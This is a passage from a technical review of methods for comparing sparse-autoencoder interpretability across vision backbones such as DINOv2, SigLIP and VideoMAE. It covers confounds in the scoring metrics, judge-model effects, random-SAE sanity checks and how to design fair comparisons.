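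We can't predict from the loss how often these errors occur in practice, because that depends on how strongly each backbone represents its features and how many features it has. The share of false differences varied from 50% to 98% even among pairs of language models, so we can't apply any of these figures to vision. We also don't know whether the models would still agree if latents were selected separately for each model. Researchers can't copy the steering tests directly, because DINOv2 and SigLIP don't produce text. They would have to measure the effect of steering on a classifier or on a system such as LLaVA that describes images.

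A good first experiment would compare two vision transformers trained on the same images with the same objective but from different random starts. Most features that a crosscoder labels as specific to one of them would probably be false differences, and their number would give a baseline for comparing DINOv2 with SigLIP. A second experiment would test whether the crosscoder finds a real difference that researchers have planted, like the pink square in Kondapaneni and colleagues' bird photographs. A reliable method should assign the square to the model that learned to use it and label nearly everything else as shared.

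## Measuring latents across different vision backbones

Researchers can also compare two backbones by the quality of their latents, for example by asking whether DINOv2's latents have clearer meanings than SigLIP's. Each SAE gets its own score, so researchers don't need to match latents or train a joint dictionary. But most of these scores are meant to rank SAEs trained on the same backbone.

A score depends on the backbone as well as the SAE. When all the SAEs share a backbone, its influence is roughly the same for each and mostly doesn't change their ranking, but this influence no longer cancels out when the backbones differ. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), a collection of tests for language-model SAEs, warns that comparisons between models can mislead for this reason. One of its tests, Targeted Probe Perturbation, changes the latents for a concept and measures how the accuracy of a linear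 classifier changes. If the classifier starts at 95% on one network and 60% on another, and guessing gives 50%, accuracy can fall by 45 points on the first network but only 10 on the second, however good the latents are.

### Sixty SAEs on five backbones

In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng (2026) trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet activations from five ViT-B backbones with four kinds of pretraining, and scored every SAE on seven metrics. They then calculated how much of the variance in each metric came from the backbone and how much from the SAE's settings.

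For example, suppose two SAEs on one backbone score 0.30 and 0.34, and two on another score 0.60 and 0.64. Each backbone's average lies 0.15 from the overall average, and each SAE's score lies 0.02 from its backbone's average. Differences between backbones therefore account for $0.15^2/(0.15^2 + 0.02^2)$, or 98%, of the variance.

In the real data, the backbone explained over 90% of the variance on three metrics and over 60% on five. Reconstruction error was the only metric on which the SAE's settings mattered more than the backbone. Gohil and colleagues conclude that tests on a single backbone often measure the backbone more than the SAE.

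The exact shares depend on the settings tested, and a wider range of dictionary sizes would probably increase the SAE's share. A large share for the backbone could mean that the backbones differ in the property of interest, or that the metric behaves differently across them. A comparison of backbones has to rule out the second explanation.

MAE gave the most striking result, on the metric for spatial coherence. This metric, one of seven, roughly measures whether the patches where a latent fires lie together or are scattered over the image. SAEs trained on MAE showed no spatial structure beyond chance in any configuration, while those trained on the other four backbones showed a lot. One badly tuned SAE can't explain this. MAE could lack a representation of regions and objects, or it could represent them in a form that this kind of SAE doesn't recover. Training a supervised linear classifier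 to find object outlines in MAE's patch vectors would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Gohil and colleagues also report a rank correlation of −0.70 across backbones between reconstruction error and how well the reconstruction preserves performance on later tasks. They describe the two as diverging, so they presumably measure preservation as a loss, with lower values being better. If higher values were better, the negative correlation would mean that lower error goes with better preservation. On the loss reading, the backbones that SAEs reconstruct most accurately tend to lose the most performance. This is possible because an SAE reduces its error most by capturing high-variance directions, which a task may not need.

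Monosemanticity did not predict fine-grained classification either. A latent that fires on every small brown bird is consistent, but it doesn't help distinguish one sparrow from another.

Scores can also be unreliable within a single network. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on a language model, with three seeds each and nine measurements during training. For 15 of 34 metrics, the choice of variant explained less than 10% of the variance in scores, and the seed and the point in training explained the rest. Chanin advises against using two of SAEBench's metrics, including Targeted Probe Perturbation.

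### VideoMAE and DINOv2 under two judges

The clearest example of a misleading comparison is in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026). Dokme and Vishwanath trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, and on VideoMAE, which learned from videos. They used 10,000 clips of people handling objects. Each SAE had 6,144 latents, with 64 active per patch. For each backbone, they trained a standard SAE and five variants, most of which encourage the same latents to stay active from one frame to the next.

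The Monosemanticity Score (MS) of a latent is the activation-weighted similarity of the inputs that activate it. Similarity was first measured with each backbone's own vectors, which gave scores of about 0.97 for VideoMAE's SAE latents and between 0.32 and 0.37 for DINOv2's. When similarity was measured with CLIP's vectors for both backbones, the scores were all about 0.68.

The difference probably comes from how each backbone arranges its vectors. Suppose every clip's vector is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and a deviation of length 1, perpendicular to the shared vector and to the other clips' deviations. Any two clips then have a cosine similarity of $9/(9 + 1) = 0.90$, and a latent that fired on random clips would have an MS of 0.90. In a backbone without the shared vector, such a latent would score 0. VideoMAE's 0.97 may therefore be close to its lowest possible score.

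The ranking of the SAEs within each backbone hardly changed with the judge. For both DINOv2 and VideoMAE, the same variant came first under either judge and the same variant came last. The MS could therefore be used to choose between SAEs on one backbone, even though the difference of about 0.6 between the backbones disappeared with a different judge.

Pach and colleagues used a separate model, DINOv2, to score latents from CLIP. Dokme and Vishwanath changed this protocol by scoring each backbone's latents with the backbone itself, though they describe this as a limitation of the protocol they took from Pach and colleagues.

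An outside judge brings its own minimum score. As mentioned earlier, CLIP's original neurons average 0.48 with CLIP as the judge and 0.01 with DINOv2. SigLIP's neurons also average 0.48 with CLIP as the judge. The minimum therefore seems to depend on the judge and the images more than on the backbone under study, which makes it possible to correct for it:

$$\text{MS}_{\text{adj}} = \frac{\text{MS} - \text{MS}_0}{1 - \text{MS}_0}$$

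Here $\text{MS}_0$ is the score of a unit that fires regardless of content. One of Pach and colleagues' SAEs for CLIP had an average MS of 0.23 when scored with DINOv2 and 0.62 when scored with CLIP. After the correction, with the neurons' average under each model as $\text{MS}_0$, the scores are 0.22 and 0.27. People also agreed with the MS about equally often whichever model was used for scoring.

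Dokme and Vishwanath don't give this minimum for CLIP on their clips. Most of the clips show hands and objects, so CLIP may rate even unrelated ones as similar, and 0.68 could be close to the minimum for both backbones. Their conclusion that the two are equally monosemantic is therefore too strong. CLIP also learned from still images, so it may fail to detect a movement that two clips share, such as pushing something from left to right, which would put VideoMAE at a disadvantage. Dokme and Vishwanath say that CLIP isn't a neutral judge, and their more cautious claim, that the original difference depends on the choice of judge, is well supported.

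### Scoring explanations with captions

Similarity between images is only a stand-in for whether people can understand a latent. In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a more direct test from language models, the autointerpretability score (AIS). It measures whether a description of a latent is good enough to predict where the latent fires:

1. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have LLaVA write a caption for every square.
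2. Find the ten images that activate the latent most. Give a language model the captions from five of them, with the latent's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask it for the common concept.
3. Give the language model this concept and the captions from the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in every square.
4. Calculate the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

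To check the AIS against human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues had 16 people do the same task with images instead of captions, for one latent that responds to branches and one that responds to water. The people's scores and the language model's correlated at 0.62 across 14 images, but with so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The test also covered only two latents with simple meanings, so it can't show that the AIS works for abstract ones. A control provides better evidence for the method. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average AIS fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions do carry information about where the latents fire.

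They then compared the AIS with six other measures, including $R^2$, sparsity and the MS, for three types of SAE on three backbones and three image collections. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected. The AIS and the MS did not correlate. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to establish that a vision SAE is interpretable.

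Their results also show that the choice of SAE can change how the backbones rank. The table gives the average AIS across the three image collections. Matching pursuit selects latents one at a time instead of all at once.

| SAE type | DINOv2 | Supervised ViT | SigLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| TopK | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

SigLIP seems to have the most interpretable latents with ReLU SAEs, but it has the least interpretable ones with matching pursuit. By contrast, the supervised ViT ranked first on the MS, DINOv2 second and SigLIP third for every type of SAE and every image collection. We would expect this fixed order if the MS mainly reflected the backbone. Correlations pooled across the three backbones could therefore hide some agreement between measures within each backbone.

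There are other reasons to be cautious about the low correlations. The image collections were small. One had 4,572 pictures and another 5,794, compared with 1.28 million in ImageNet, so the SAEs may have been poor. The MS values were also unusually low, between 0.0004 and 0.11. The SAEs with the most active latents scored highest, whereas Pach and colleagues found that sparser SAEs score higher. Both results would make sense if Chiaburu and colleagues used the MS formula as printed, which doesn't divide by the sum of the weights. In that case, part of the disagreement between the MS and the AIS would come from the formula.

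Captions have limits too, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. Each square of the grid covers 16 of DINOv2's patches, and they asked LLaVA to describe only textures, shapes and colours. A latent for accidents or for lines that meet at a vanishing point could score badly because the captions never mention such things. The method could therefore favour backbones whose latents are easy to put into words. The average AIS for the same SAE also ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 depending on which version of Google's Gemma did the task.

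### Testing latents against annotated concepts

Existing human labels on images can replace both the similarity judge and the captions. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used CUB, which contains bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, and COCO, which contains everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each attribute, they looked for latents that are active on the images with that attribute and inactive on the others.

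The $F_1$ score measures how well a latent fits an attribute. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's images that have the attribute) and recall (the share of images with the attribute on which the latent fires). Suppose 100 images show a bird with a striped belly, and a latent fires on 60 of them and on 20 other images. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and $F_1$ is 0.67.

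Because an SAE may split one attribute over several latents, Klotz and colleagues let up to three latents represent it together. They pick the best latent, set aside the birds it fires on, and look for the latent that best covers the rest. If a second latent fires on 30 of the remaining 40 striped birds and on no others, the pair has an $F_1$ of 0.86.

A latent can fit an attribute by responding to something that occurs with it, such as the reeds where striped birds live. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one while keeping the bird's pose and the background. For COCO, they removed all instances of one object. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. Their TAPAScore takes how often the latents for the added attribute switch on, minus how often they switch off, and adds the reverse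 difference for the removed attribute. If the latents for the added attribute switch on in 70% of image pairs and those for the removed attribute switch off in 60%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 1.3 out of a possible 2.

Both tests clearly separated trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations, and the TAPAScore fell almost to zero without training. The average MS hardly changed. An untrained TopK latent still fires on the images whose vectors lie closest to its random direction, and those images may well resemble one another, which could explain why. The MS also describes individual latents, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that its average was not designed to score a whole SAE.

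Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better in many settings, but their latents often responded less reliably to the edited images. On the bird images, TopK SAEs matched best at 2,048 latents, while their TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. A larger dictionary has more latents that could match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

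These tests suit comparisons of backbones because they check every backbone for the same attributes, such as a striped belly. But they only cover what people have annotated, so a test on bird attributes would miss a backbone's excellent latents for perspective. Klotz and colleagues name the quality of the annotations as the main limitation. They also used a Large CLIP model and a Small DINOv2 model, so any difference between these two could come from size as well as training.

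Klotz and colleagues trained a supervised linear classifier for each attribute on the original embeddings, and these classifiers scored well above the latents. Such classifiers are a useful reference point when comparing backbones. If two backbones' latents score the same but the classifiers do much better on one, that backbone contains more information about the attributes than its SAE has isolated.

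### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) question whether good scores mean that an SAE has found a network's features. They started with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. The test is severe, since about 20 features were active at once in 100 dimensions.

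For real activations from language models, they trained SAEs in which part of the network stayed random:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder vectors keep their random starting values.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder vector must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions to which the latents respond stay random.

The table compares the fully trained SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with the best of these baselines on each test.

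| Test | Fully trained | Best baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Descriptions that predict activation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These numbers are less damaging than they first appear, because no single baseline was best on every test. Across three sets of activations, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baseline in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at identifying concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing facts in 20 of 30.

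The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A vector of length one with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. It can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature, while a random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach about 0.02. With either a frozen or a soft-frozen decoder, the encoder is free to learn and determines when a latent fires, so it makes sense that people or language models can describe such latents. The frozen encoder is a stricter control, and only about 30% of its latents had descriptions that predicted their activation with more than 70% accuracy.

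There is less evidence for vision models. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on four layers of CLIP by inspecting images. Some trained latents had clearer meanings in two of the layers, but many in the other two were ambiguous. Dokme and Vishwanath trained an SAE with a frozen random decoder on DINOv2. Its $R^2$ was 0.58, compared with 0.91 for a normal SAE, but classifiers trained on the two SAEs' latents recognised actions about equally well (19.6% and 19.7%). Classification accuracy therefore can't show that a vision dictionary contains the right directions.

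Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing current tests, not SAEs in general, and some tests do reject random dictionaries. In Karl Li's experiments on DINOv2 and SigLIP, for example, no latent passed when the second SAE had random decoder vectors. In comparisons between backbones, equally high interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence that either dictionary contains its backbone's own features. Researchers should at least run the same comparison with frozen SAEs and report how much of the result remains.

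### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The SAEs for different backbones have to be trained and scored on the same images, with enough images for training. The vectors should also cover comparable parts of each image. In the video study, DINOv2 produced 4,096 patch vectors per clip and VideoMAE produced 1,568, so the two sets of SAEs had different amounts of training data. VideoMAE was also pretrained on the dataset that the clips came from. Researchers can't undo such differences afterwards, but they can choose backbones with the same pretraining data if they want to isolate the effect of the pretraining objective.

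Using the same layer number in both backbones is not enough for a fair comparison. Dokme and Vishwanath found that DINOv2's activations became more useful for recognising actions towards the last layer, while VideoMAE's already did well at layer 7 of 12. It's safer to score several layers of each backbone and compare the scores across layers. If researchers report only the best layer, they should choose it on separate images and search the same number of layers in each backbone.

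SAE settings raise a similar problem when the backbones have different widths. *Same Concept, Different Directions* keeps the ratio of latents to dimensions constant, so a backbone with vectors twice as wide gets twice as many latents. Equal settings can still produce dictionaries of unequal quality, since the same number of active latents may explain 80% of the variance in one backbone and 60% in the other. Researchers could compare the backbones at equal sparsity and again at equal $R^2$. They should also repeat the comparison with more than one type of SAE, given the reversal in SigLIP's ranking.

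The model used to score similarity should not be one of the backbones being compared. Using two scoring models with different training is better than using one, because CLIP may give higher scores to a backbone that also learned from captions. The scores should be compared with a baseline from units that fire at random on the same images, and ideally checked against human judgments for latents from both backbones.

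Finally, each backbone needs several SAEs trained with different seeds. In the video study, the standard deviation of classification accuracy across three seeds was at most 0.3 percentage points, but this doesn't mean that the SAEs learned the same latents. To claim that one backbone's latents are more interpretable on average, researchers must show a difference larger than the spread between seeds. To claim that one backbone has a particular latent that the other lacks, they must use the stricter test described earlier and look for that latent in several SAEs for each backbone.
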